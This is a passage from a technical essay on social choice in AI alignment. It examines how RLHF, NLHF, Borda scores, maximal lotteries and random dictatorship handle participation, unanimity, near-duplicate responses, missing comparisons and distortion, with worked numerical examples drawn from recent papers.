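With a penalty, the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). This is positive whenever the reference policy can produce x, so a response that every rater considers worse than another still appears sometimes, which violates both ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency. A weaker guarantee holds if r is the Borda score. The trained policy then has the highest expected Borda score of all policies at least as close to the reference policy, so no policy in that group can be at least as good for every rater and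 better for one.

Whether raters still gain by joining depends on whether the scores are totals or averages. Suppose first that r(x) is the total number of points. A newcomer who gives u(x) points to response x multiplies its probability by exp(u(x)/β), and all the probabilities are then divided by a common factor so that they add up to one. Because the multiplier is larger for responses she ranks higher, her top k responses gain probability at the expense of the rest, for every k. The new lottery strictly dominates the old one unless she is indifferent among all the responses, so the rule has very strong SD-participation.

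If the reference policy is also uniform, the rule treats responses alike and uses only net counts. It is then a pairwise rule with very strong SD-participation, and the table in the second section listed whether such a rule exists as an open question. The 2015 proposal, which fails with four or more responses, adds up the exponentials of a response's margins. This rule instead adds the margins first and then takes the exponential, which works for any number of responses. Like every pairwise rule with very strong SD-participation, it can't respect unanimity, because it never gives any response a probability of 1.

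A Bradley-Terry fit, however, depends on proportions. If every rater had an exact double, the fitted scores would not change, whereas total points would double. Average points are therefore the closer model, and with averages strong participation fails. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, β = ½, and a single rater ranks the responses a, b, c, giving them 2, 1 and 0 points. A second rater then joins with the ranking b, a, c:

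| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points with one rater | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Average points with two raters | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Probability | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |

The newcomer's favourite is now four times as likely, but her last choice is also about one and a half times as likely. The first rater placed a two places above c, while the newcomer places it only one place above, so the average gap between a and c shrinks even though both raters prefer a.

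The same thing happens with a fitted Bradley-Terry model. Suppose nine raters rank the responses a, b, c and a tenth ranks them c, b, a, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The resulting policy produces a with probability 81.1%, b with 15.8% and c with 3.1%. Adding an eleventh rater who ranks them b, a, c changes these probabilities to 74.5%, 22.0% and 3.5%. Since this makes c more likely, an eleventh rater who cared only about avoiding c would have done better not to take part.

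The damage is limited. With average points, a newcomer gives her favourite the most points possible and her last choice none, so her ballot can't lower her favourite's average or raise her last choice's. Her favourite therefore can't become less likely while her last choice becomes more likely. Leaving could give her a strictly dominating lottery only if all the raters already agree on both the best response and the worst. The effect on her last choice is also tiny when the penalty is weak. For the two raters in the table, β = 0.1 gives c a probability below one in a million, with or without the newcomer. A developer who uses Borda points directly can remove the problem by dividing the totals by a fixed number instead of the current number of raters, which also worked for penalized NLHF.

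### When the reward model must generalize

A reward model has to score text that no rater has seen, so it can't set each response's score independently of the others. According to Lambert, the final layer, which outputs the score, is often linear. If developers train only that layer, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. The result holds even if every rater has ranked every response, and it applies to a wide class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

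Their proof uses six responses. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, reduce this to four, and the following example uses their approach. Each response has two features, length and clarity, measured relative to response c:

| Response | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Seven raters value length and clarity equally, so they rank the responses a, b, d, c. Three raters want short answers and don't care about clarity, so they rank them d, c, b, a. All ten prefer d to c, but the best linear fit ranks d below c because it gives 0.206 points per unit of length and only 0.019 per unit of clarity.

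Clarity gets so little weight because the comparisons record which response won but not by how much. Responses a and b differ only in length, and a wins by seven votes to three. Response b is both longer and clearer than c, yet it wins by the same seven to three. Length alone can explain that result, so the fit attributes almost nothing to clarity. The unanimous vote for d can't correct this, because d and c are nearly identical. To predict that vote with any confidence, the model would need weights in the hundreds, which would ruin its predictions for the pairs on which raters disagree. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Comparisons with large feature differences, or in directions that occur often, have the most influence on how the fit allocates it.

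The error matters little for c and d, which are almost the same and whose scores differ by less than 0.002, but the weights also apply to new responses. Suppose two responses that nobody has compared differ in the same way on a larger scale, with one 5 units shorter and 10 units clearer than the other. All ten raters would prefer the shorter, clearer response, yet it scores 0.84 lower. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy would choose the other response more than 99.9% of the time.

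A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are suitably bounded. For polynomials of degree two, eight responses and three raters are enough. The construction first uses most of the responses to determine the whole function. It then splits one response into two near-copies that all raters rank in the same order, placed so that the function ranks them in the opposite order.

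These theorems take a fixed model and construct data on which it fails, so they don't show how often a large reward model makes such errors. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to any fixed transformer architecture, the type of network used in language models. They also point out that unanimity becomes rare as the number of raters grows, but they have in mind a different use, in which a few written principles such as helpfulness and honesty act as the voters.

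Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects unanimity, even on pairs that nobody has compared, if at least two raters differ and the comparisons all have the same length and cover all directions in feature space evenly. Rescaling easily makes the lengths equal, but even coverage may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. Even coverage isn't enough if the lengths vary.

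Richer features can help a reward model satisfy unanimity, but they can't resolve a majority cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart, and the other from preferences that no set of scores can fit. As the features become richer, the first part shrinks, but the second can grow because more cycles become visible.

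In their example, three responses form a majority cycle like the one in the first section. A model given only one of two features must score two of the responses equally. A model given both features could separate them, but its best fit, like the first model's, is three equal scores. The second feature therefore moves error from one part to the other without reducing the total. In general, richer features can't make the best possible fit worse, because a model can ignore the extra detail. In experiments on real preference data, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail. That must reflect how well training finds good scores, since adding features would never increase the error if the fitting were perfect.

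### Near-copies of a response

Borda scores also depend on which responses the developer includes. In the five-rater example where b wins although a beats it head to head, suppose c is a slightly worse rewording of b. Without c, a wins by three votes to two. With c included, b moves ahead because all five raters rank it above c.

The policy can magnify this. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, it chooses response a 98% of the time when the data contains only a and b. After the developer adds c, that falls below 5%, although no rater has changed her mind about a and b. A maximal lottery would choose a in both cases.

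Such rewordings could enter the data by accident. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit isn't robust to near-copies, and they illustrate this with the prompt "Describe Paris". They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write the descriptions and play three types of rater who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The reward model scored descriptions about romance highest on the original data, but it scored descriptions about art highest after they added near-copies. They built the example to show the effect and don't claim to know how common it is in real datasets.

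Their solution weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third is added at (0.9, 1), it takes most of the third's weight, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The scores then follow a weighted Borda count, in which beating a response with many near-copies adds less to a response's score.

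This correction preserves both guarantees that Borda's rule offers when there is no drift penalty. As long as all the weights are positive, a rater still gives more points to responses she ranks higher, which is all the proofs require. The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity, but not on the ballots. A developer can therefore correct for near-copies without giving any rater a reason to abstain.

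### Missing comparisons

The participation proof also requires complete ballots, but real raters label only a few pairs. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts RLHF data, which has about as many responses as comparisons, with chess ratings, where each player plays many games. Procaccia and colleagues note that if a model writes new responses for each comparison, every response appears only once.

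An honest label can hurt the rater who gives it. Suppose raters have compared each pair of three responses, a, b and c, ten times. Responses a and c won five comparisons each against each other, and each beat b by six to four. Their fitted scores are equal, so without a drift penalty, and assuming equal reference probabilities, the policy gives each half the time. A new rater ranks the responses c, a, b, but the developer asks her to compare only a and b. She truthfully picks a, which raises its lead over b to seven to four and its score above c's. The policy then gives a every time, so she no longer gets c, her first choice.

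Her favourite's probability has fallen from one half to zero, and her second choice has replaced it. Declining the task would have given her a strictly dominating lottery, so even the plain grade of participation fails. A full ballot would have prevented this, because her votes for c over both a and b would have counted too. The failure requires only that the developer ask about some pairs and not others, and it can occur without a drift penalty, a restriction on the scores or a dishonest rater.

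### Majority votes as labels

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. With majority labels, every share P(x ≻ y) is 1 or 0, or ½ if there is a tie. A response's Borda score is then the number of majority contests it wins, with ties counting half, and ranking responses by this score is Copeland's rule.

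Copeland's rule always elects a Condorcet winner, which Borda's rule doesn't, but it loses the participation guarantee. As the table in the second section shows, rules that see only majority winners can't combine ex post efficiency with even the plain grade when there are four or more responses. Copeland's rule is ex post efficient, since a response that everyone prefers to another wins every contest that the other wins and also beats it directly. It must therefore sometimes reward a rater for leaving. Six raters are enough to show this:

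| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | d, a, b, c |
| 1 | d, a, c, b |
| 1 | c, d, a, b |
| 1 | c, b, d, a |

Response a beats b and c but loses to d, so it has 2 points. Response b ties with c and d and loses to a, so it has 1 point. Responses c and d have 1½ points each, so a wins. Now a seventh rater joins with the ranking a, b, c, d. Her vote breaks both of b's ties in its favour, which raises b to 2 points. Response a gains no points because it still loses to d, by four votes to three. So a and b tie, and her favourite's chance of winning falls from 1 to ½.

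If the developer had kept the individual votes, a would have led under Borda's rule both before and after she joined, and her ballot would have widened its lead. Her ballot is harmful because the developer discarded the minority's votes.

Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward model trained on majority labels reproduces the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form a ranking that the model's features can express. But they prove that every linear rule based only on majority winners sometimes violates unanimity.

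One proposed rule satisfies both standards. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins among those the features allow in that place, and it never places a response above one that every rater prefers to it. But if the features allow every ranking, this is Copeland's rule, so with random tie-breaking the seventh rater would still have done better not to take part.

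## Can a random dictatorship be learned from pairwise labels and run as one model?

A random dictatorship can be learned from pairwise labels and run as one model if the model only chooses between two responses at a time. The developer can then pool the raters' labels as usual, and if raters label consistently, the trained model is, on average, as good for each of them as a random dictatorship. If the model chooses among three or more responses, pairwise labels aren't enough to work out how often a random dictatorship would pick each one. Two recent papers prove these results.

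### Two populations with the same vote counts

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, proved the negative result with an example of two populations:

| | Rankings | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| First population | a third each: a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b | ⅓a + ⅓b + ⅓c |
| Second population | two thirds a, b, c; one third c, b, a | ⅔a + ⅓c |

In both populations, two thirds of the raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and two thirds prefer b to c. A method that uses only these frequencies must return the same lottery for both, so it can match random dictatorship in at most one of them. More labels wouldn't help, because the frequencies are already exact.

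The error can be large. Suppose there are M responses and every pair splits the raters evenly. Any lottery a method returns must give some response a probability of at most 1/M. But those even splits could arise because half of the raters rank that response first and the other half rank it last, and random dictatorship would then choose it half the time. So no method can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its share of first places, which is a fifth when there are ten responses.

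### What a model does for each rater

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should get a kidney or which of two chatbot answers is better. Each option has measurable features, and a rater's utility is a weighted sum of them. θₙ denotes rater n's weights, θ the model's weights, and α the difference between the two options' features. The model picks the first option with probability σ(α·θ), where α·θ is the weighted sum of the differences.

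A rater's welfare is the utility she gets from the model's choices beyond what a coin flip would give her:

Uₙ(θ) = average over choices of (α·θₙ) · (σ(α·θ) − ½).

Her weights are the same in every term, so they factor out:

Uₙ(θ) = θₙ · ψ(θ), with ψ(θ) = average over choices of α · (σ(α·θ) − ½).

Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ(θ) the model's impact. It measures how far the model's choices push outcomes along each feature. Two models with the same impact are equally good for every rater, even if they choose differently on particular pairs.

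Suppose each of the three responses above is its own feature, so that each weight is the score of one response, and all three pairs come up equally often. The impact then has one entry per response, which measures how much more often the model picks that response than a coin flip would. A dictator who ranks the responses a, b, c always picks a from the two pairs that contain it and never picks c, so her impact is ⅓ for a, 0 for b and −⅓ for c.

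### Turning the lottery into one set of weights

A developer could run a random dictatorship by training a separate model for each rater and drawing one at random for every choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can do the same job:

1. Every choice contributes α times a number between −½ and ½. The possible impacts therefore form a convex set, which means that it contains the average of any of its members.
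2. A dictator's ideal model always picks the option she prefers. If the developer draws the dictator at random, the expected impact is the average of the raters' ideal impacts, so it lies in the set.
3. The impact ψ(θ) is the gradient of the average of log(1 + exp(α·θ)) − ½α·θ. This function is strictly convex, apart from directions in which the options never differ, so no two sets of weights have the same gradient. Its gradients also reach every point inside the set.
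4. If the target lies inside the set, exactly one set of weights therefore produces it. If the target lies on the edge, the weights must grow without limit and the model only approaches it. This happens, for example, when every rater ranks c last, because σ never quite reaches 0 or 1.

For the first population, the average of the ideal impacts is 1/9 for a, 0 for b and −1/9 for c. Scores of 0.94, 0.47 and 0 produce this impact:

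| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Model picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 66.7% | 61.5% |
| b or c | 66.7% | 61.5% |
| a or c | 66.7% | 71.8% |

The model picks option a less often against b than a random dictator would, and more often against c. These differences cancel in a's total, and the same is true of b and c. So each rater's expected utility is the same as under the lottery, even though all three pairwise percentages differ.

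The theorem assumes fixed features. Training often also changes how the model represents its options, and then the guarantee is only approximate. The developer must also know roughly which choices the model will face.

### Pooled labels as a randomly drawn rater

Ordinary reward modelling finds such weights without anyone intending it. Let μ be the share of labels that favour the first option in a given choice. At the best Bradley-Terry fit θ̂, the average of α · (μ − σ(α·θ̂)) is zero. Rearranging gives

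ψ(θ̂) = average over choices of α · (μ − ½).

The right side is the impact of drawing one labeler at random for each choice and copying her label. Pooled RLHF therefore has the same expected impact as a randomly drawn labeler. With one feature per response, the equation is the matching condition from the previous section, under which the fit gets each response's total right but not its individual contests.

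If labels contain no noise and each rater's share of the labels is the same for every pair, this procedure is a random dictatorship. If the shares vary between pairs, raters have different weights on different choices, but they still can't gain by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for any rule that decides each choice separately and never makes an option less likely when it gains support, such as a majority vote on each choice. Gibbard's theorem doesn't exclude such rules because it assumes raters can have any utilities over the outcomes, whereas here the utilities come from a limited set of feature weights.

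A policy that always gives the response with the highest fitted score follows Borda's rule, as the previous section described, but a model that uses the same scores to choose between two responses with the fitted odds acts, on average, like a random dictator. The identity requires the fitted odds and training choices that resemble the ones the model will face. A policy gives the fitted odds with a drift penalty of β = 1 and equal reference probabilities but, as the first section showed, not with a weaker penalty. A penalty on the size of the weights shifts the impact by the size of that penalty times the weights.

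### Why the two results agree

A random dictatorship choosing between two responses needs only the pairwise frequencies, because the dictator picks whichever response she prefers. With three responses, she picks her favourite, and the pairwise frequencies aren't enough to work out how many raters have each favourite. The two populations above have the same average ideal impact, and a model that only makes two-way choices can treat them alike without harming anyone.

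The difference appears when the policy uses the same scores to choose among all three responses. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, it gives response a 50% of the time, b 31% and c 19%. These probabilities don't match random dictatorship in either population, and in the second, random dictatorship would never choose b because it is nobody's favourite. A chatbot is closer to this case than to a choice between two responses, because it can write a practically unlimited range of texts. A developer could still have it draft two answers and use the fitted scores to choose between them, which would make the process a random dictatorship over the two drafts.

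The papers also assume different information about individuals. Kim and colleagues allow only anonymous frequencies, whereas the compilation theorem starts from each rater's own weights. Anonymous labels are enough when they contain no noise and every rater contributes equally. With noise, a response can win 70% of the labels because 70% of raters consistently prefer it, or because every rater leans towards it but sometimes picks the other. A random dictatorship would choose the response 70% of the time in the first case and always in the second. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to know which labels came from the same person.

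Knowing which rater gave each label also lets the developer decide how much each rater counts. Pooled training gives a rater who labels ten times as many pairs ten times the weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can reach any weighted average of raters' preferences by reweighting their individual labels. If every rater counts equally on every pair, at most one set of weights can reproduce the pooled frequencies. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a single policy best serves people who disagree by maximizing their average reward, but that this requires information about the annotators.

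### When a newcomer gains

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure how including one person's data changes other people's welfare, but they don't prove a participation guarantee. One follows from their identity in a few lines. Suppose n raters each label every pair equally often, and their pooled labels give the impact ψ. A newcomer's labels alone would give ψ′. Together they give

(n · ψ + ψ′)/(n + 1).

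Without noise, ψ′ is her ideal impact, so she can't lose by joining, and she strictly gains unless the model was already ideal for her. Her labels depend only on which response she prefers in each pair, so this holds for any utilities that give the same preferences. The formula is the same as the one for random dictatorship in the second section, with impacts in place of lotteries.

A noiseless newcomer can't end up worse off by taking part, even if she labels only a few pairs, provided that the developer keeps each pair's weight in the training data fixed. In the previous section, a rater who ranked the responses c, a, b was asked only about a and b, and she lost c by labeling honestly. If the model instead makes two-way choices with the fitted odds, her label makes c lose to a slightly more often and beat b slightly more often, so c's total chance of being chosen doesn't change. This only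 moves probability from b to a, which she prefers.

Noise breaks the guarantee. Suppose there is a single pair and nine raters strongly prefer the same answer, with a utility gap of 4. They choose it σ(4) = 98.2% of the time, and so does the model. A tenth rater prefers it too, but with a gap of only 1, so she chooses it 73.1% of the time. After she joins, the model chooses it

(9 × 98.2% + 73.1%)/10 = 95.7% of the time.

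All ten raters agree on which answer is better, but adding one of them makes that answer less likely to be chosen. She would get a lottery that strictly dominates her current one if she left, so even the plain grade of participation fails.

With a single pair of answers, a newcomer loses by joining if the model already picks her preferred answer more often than she does. This puts hesitant raters who agree with a confident majority at risk. If the tenth rater preferred the other answer, again with a gap of 1, her joining would raise that answer's frequency from 1.8% to 8.9%.

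A developer can fix this by setting a fixed number of places in the rater pool and filling the empty ones with coin flips. A new rater then replaces a coin flip, which is never better for her than her own labels. In the example, the model gives the answer 93.4% of the time with nine raters and one coin flip, and 95.7% of the time once the tenth rater joins. The drawback is that the model is less decisive whenever places are empty. The developer could instead estimate each rater's preferences and count only which response she prefers, but this requires knowing which rater gave each label.

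The hesitant rater can also solve the problem herself by picking her preferred answer every time. The model then chooses it 98.4% of the time, slightly more than before she joined. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that when labels are noisy, a rater who multiplies her true weights by some number does better the larger that number is, so she has no best report. This exaggeration is hard to call a lie, since it can consist of always clicking the response she leans towards. If every rater did it, the noise would disappear and the model would approach a random dictatorship, under which no rater gains by exaggerating. The remaining gap shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive.

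Some noise is normal even in serious decisions. In the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, 23% of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen, and people changed their answer on 6.9% of these.

### Approximating the shares of first places

Since no method can recover random dictatorship over many responses from pairwise frequencies, Kim and colleagues ask how close one can get. They propose two standards:

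- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response's probability must be at least α times its share of first places. With α = 1, this is random dictatorship.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** if the raters who share a favourite change their ballots in any way, its probability must stay below γ₁w + γ₂, where w is their share of all raters, γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can then make its favourite certain only if it includes everyone.

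RLHF without a drift penalty and NLHF fail both standards for every value of α and γ. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, both methods always give that response and never the one the other 49% prefer. RLHF also fails the second standard in the fourth section's example of a lie under Borda's rule, where b became certain although only half of the raters ranked it first.

Kim and colleagues' rule uses each response's worst head-to-head result, u(x), which is the smallest share of raters who prefer x to any single other response. Everyone who ranks x first prefers it to all the others, so its share of first places can't exceed u(x). The rule gives each response a probability proportional to u(x). In both populations above, u(x) is 2/3 for a and 1/3 each for b and c, so the rule returns ½a + ¼b + ¼c. Every response gets at least 75% of its share of first places in each population.

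That figure is one divided by the sum of the limits, and the same formula gives a guarantee for any data, so a developer can compute it before using the rule. With two responses, the rule is exactly random dictatorship. A group with a share w of the raters can't manipulate the rule to push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. This limit is loose, since it allows a fifth of the raters to reach 60%, but it is tighter when the favourite does badly in at least one head-to-head contest.

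Kim and colleagues don't examine participation, but a small example shows that the strong grade fails. Suppose eight raters rank the responses a, c, b and one ranks them c, b, a. The worst head-to-head counts are 8 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, so a is chosen with a probability of 89%. A tenth rater then joins with the ranking a, b, c. She is the first to prefer b to c, so b's count rises from 0 to 1. The counts are now 9, 1 and 1, and the probability of her favourite, a, falls to 82%.

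The plain grade holds for rankings without ties. A newcomer raises her favourite's count by one, lowers no count, and leaves her last choice's count unchanged. If her last choice had any probability before she joined, joining makes it less likely, so she can't get a dominating lottery by leaving. If it had no probability, every rater already preferred some other response to it. Removing it therefore doesn't change any other response's worst result, and the same argument applies to the remaining responses.

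A second version of the rule favours majorities more by making each probability proportional to u(x) · exp(s · u(x)). A larger s moves probability towards the response with the highest limit. (Kim and colleagues write β for s, but this β is unrelated to the drift penalty.) As s goes to infinity, the rule becomes the maximin rule from the third section, which always elects a Condorcet winner but suffers from the no-show paradox.

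Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and drew 100,000 comparisons from them per run. RLHF's choice won 77.8% of comparisons against a randomly chosen film and NLHF's won 77.1%, but both methods gave some groups' favourite films no chance of being chosen. With s = 0, their rule's choice won 59.9%, but every film's probability of being chosen was at least 49% of its share of first-place rankings. A group that misreported its rankings raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under NLHF, and less than 0.1 points under their rule with s = 1.

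Training a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gave weaker results. In one test, 1,000 simulated raters had preferences among ten colours. With s = 0, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 61.6% of comparisons, and the least represented colour got 9% of its share. Direct preference optimization won 85.7% of its comparisons but gave some colours practically nothing. In simulations with 20 responses and rankings generated the same way, the exact rule guarantees about 34% on average, so much of the shortfall probably comes from training the network.

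The second test used 52,000 prompts and two simulated groups with shares of 80% and 20%. When the groups differed in whether they wanted friendly answers, the worse-served group got 50% of its share, compared with 38% under direct preference optimization. When they differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the figures were 14% and 13%. With two kinds of answer, the exact rule would give each group its full share. The measurements are noisy because GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into groups. Kim and colleagues think this noise is mostly why changing s had less effect here than in the colour test.

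### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach draws a reward model, instead of a person, as the dictator. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. The developer trains one policy per reward model. For each request, the system can then draw a policy with probability equal to its reward model's weight, show the user several policies' answers, or let the user pick a policy.

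A calibrated set of reward models need not resemble the raters. For the first population above, a set of two models would be perfectly calibrated if one ranked the responses a, b, c and had a weight of 2/3, and the other ranked them c, b, a and had a weight of 1/3. The system would then never choose b from the three responses, although a third of the raters like it best. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and say that learning what share of raters puts each response first would require asking them to rank the responses or pick the best of several.

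Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for one prompt with known frequencies, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. But an approximately calibrated set can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly drawn raters, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the raters without losing much calibration. This keeps out extreme views, but a small minority could lose any chance of deciding an answer.

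In practice, they train the first reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, readjust the weights, and repeat. They used four datasets with several judgments per comparison. The judgments came from people in three of the datasets and from automated scores in the fourth. Sets of two to four reward models predicted the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward model that assigns the whole vote to one response in each pair.

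That baseline is easy to beat when raters disagree a lot. In one of the datasets, the average majority was only 63%. For a pair that splits 63 to 37, a model that sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.137, while one that predicts an even split has an error of 0.017. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts shares between 0 and 1, so the experiment doesn't show that several reward models are better calibrated than one. Their advantage is that each represents a consistent point of view.

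Matching the overall shares also doesn't guarantee that each group gets what it wants. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses an answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that gives that answer to the first group 20% of the time and to the second 80% of the time still matches the overall share of 50%.

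### What the developer has to collect

| Method | Data | Rater identities |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF as a random dictatorship over pairs | Consistent labels, with each rater contributing equally to every pair | Not needed for training, but needed to check these conditions |
| Compiled random dictatorship over pairs | Enough comparisons to estimate each rater's preferences | Needed |
| Rule based on worst head-to-head results | Reliable frequencies for all pairs | Not needed |
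| Calibrated set of reward models | Several raters per comparison | Not needed |
| Random dictatorship over many responses | Each rater's favourite among the candidates | Needed only to count each rater once |

Estimating individual preferences takes many labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues used Community Alignment, a dataset of over 200,000 judgments on chatbot answers from more than 3,000 people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 people with at least 20 judgments and described the answers with 15 features. With an average of 57 comparisons per person, the fitted preferences correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. A random dictatorship built from these estimates would get its dictator's preference wrong about a quarter of the time, although some of those errors reflect people's own inconsistency.

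The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes what can be learned about raters whose preferences depend on known features. With one comparison per rater, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. In a related model, asking raters to pick the best of three responses is nearly enough.

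The simplest way to get a random dictatorship is to show raters several candidate responses, ask each rater for a favourite, and train the policy to imitate those picks using the standard loss for predicting text. Ideally, the policy then gives each candidate a probability equal to its share of picks, which is a random dictatorship over the candidates. This doesn't require a reward model. Some developers may already have the data. According to the survey, developers often collect rankings of several responses and then convert them into pairs, which discards the record of which response each rater ranked first.

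## What do randomized rules cost in answer quality and safety?

Random dictatorship can greatly reduce both answer quality and safety. It can miss an answer that nearly everyone would value highly, and its chance of giving a harmful answer equals the share of raters who rank one first. Maximal lotteries do better on both counts. In the worst case, they come as close to the best average welfare as any method can with one anonymous comparison per rater, and they never produce an answer that loses to every other by majority vote. However, they may never give a large minority the answer it prefers.

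The guarantees in the previous sections mostly concern fairness before the draw. If nine raters prefer a correct answer and a tenth prefers a wrong one, random dictatorship gives each rater the same chance of deciding, so one user in ten gets the wrong answer. That user probably wasn't a rater and doesn't benefit from the raters being treated equally.

### How much welfare comparisons can miss

Voting theorists measure lost quality by distortion, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted the idea to language models. Each rater has a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for every response x, and W(p) is the raters' average utility from a lottery p. A rater prefers x to y with probability σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))), where η measures how reliably her choices follow her utilities. If she values x at 1 and y at 0, she picks x 73% of the time when η = 1 and 98% of the time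 when η = 4. (Gölz and colleagues write β for η, but it has nothing to do with the drift penalty.)

Suppose a method returns the lottery p after seeing unlimited comparisons, and q is the best lottery it could have returned. The method's distortion is the largest value of W(q)/W(p) over all possible populations of raters. A distortion of 2 means the raters always get at least half of the best achievable average.

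Some distortion is unavoidable. Let η = 4, and suppose that 2.03% of raters value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group nearly always picks a and the second leans very slightly against it, so the labels split evenly on every pair. The average value of a is about 0.020, and that of each other response is about 0.010. But if each rater gives only one comparison, any method can only guess which response is a, and with many responses a guess is almost always wrong.

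Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove that every method limited to one comparison per rater has a distortion of at least

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

if there are enough responses. D is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.07 for η = 4 and 5.0 for η = 10, so it soon becomes roughly η/2. It may seem odd that more reliable raters make the problem worse. The reason is that noise carries information about intensity, because a rater with a weak preference often picks the other response. Labels without noise reveal only the order.

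Maximal lotteries, and therefore NLHF, achieve exactly D. The proof replaces the curve σ with straight lines. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · u − (σ(η) − ½) · v.

Let u be a rater's utility from a draw of the maximal lottery p, and v her utility from a draw of the best lottery q. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and she prefers the draw from p with probability σ(η(u − v)), then σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · u − (σ(η) − ½) · v. Since p wins at least half of its comparisons with q, the left side is at least zero on average. So (σ(η) − ½) · W(q) is at most (η/4) · W(p), where W is average utility. Rearranging gives W(q)/W(p) ≤ D, where D = (η/4)/(σ(η) − ½).

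RLHF without a drift penalty picks the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at least about η when η is large. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit of D², which is of order η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers this limit to 2D when the Borda score counts all competitors equally. For η = 10, the limit falls from 25 to 10.

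| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per rater | D, about η/2 | D |
| NLHF | D | D |
| RLHF | from about η up to 2D or D² | can grow exponentially with η, or without bound |
| Random dictatorship | can grow with the number of responses | |

The last column compares each method with the best policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. RLHF can do badly under this limit. For example, let η = 10, and suppose nearly all raters value response a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but three in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Suppose also that c appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as a or b. Most raters almost never pick a or b over c, so the few who value b are enough to give it a higher score than a. If the reference policy hardly ever produces c, the KL limit restricts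 the trained policy mostly to a and b. RLHF then favors b, which has an average utility of 0.0003, over a, which has an average utility of about 0.1.

That failure occurs only when raters compare responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. If the developer chooses the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed η.

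For random dictatorship, Alipour and Goyal prove that the distortion can come close to the number of responses. Their example resembles the one in the fourth section, where 100 raters have different favourites but share a second choice that they value almost as much. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, so the number of responses puts no useful limit on the distortion.

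### A mild majority against one intense rater

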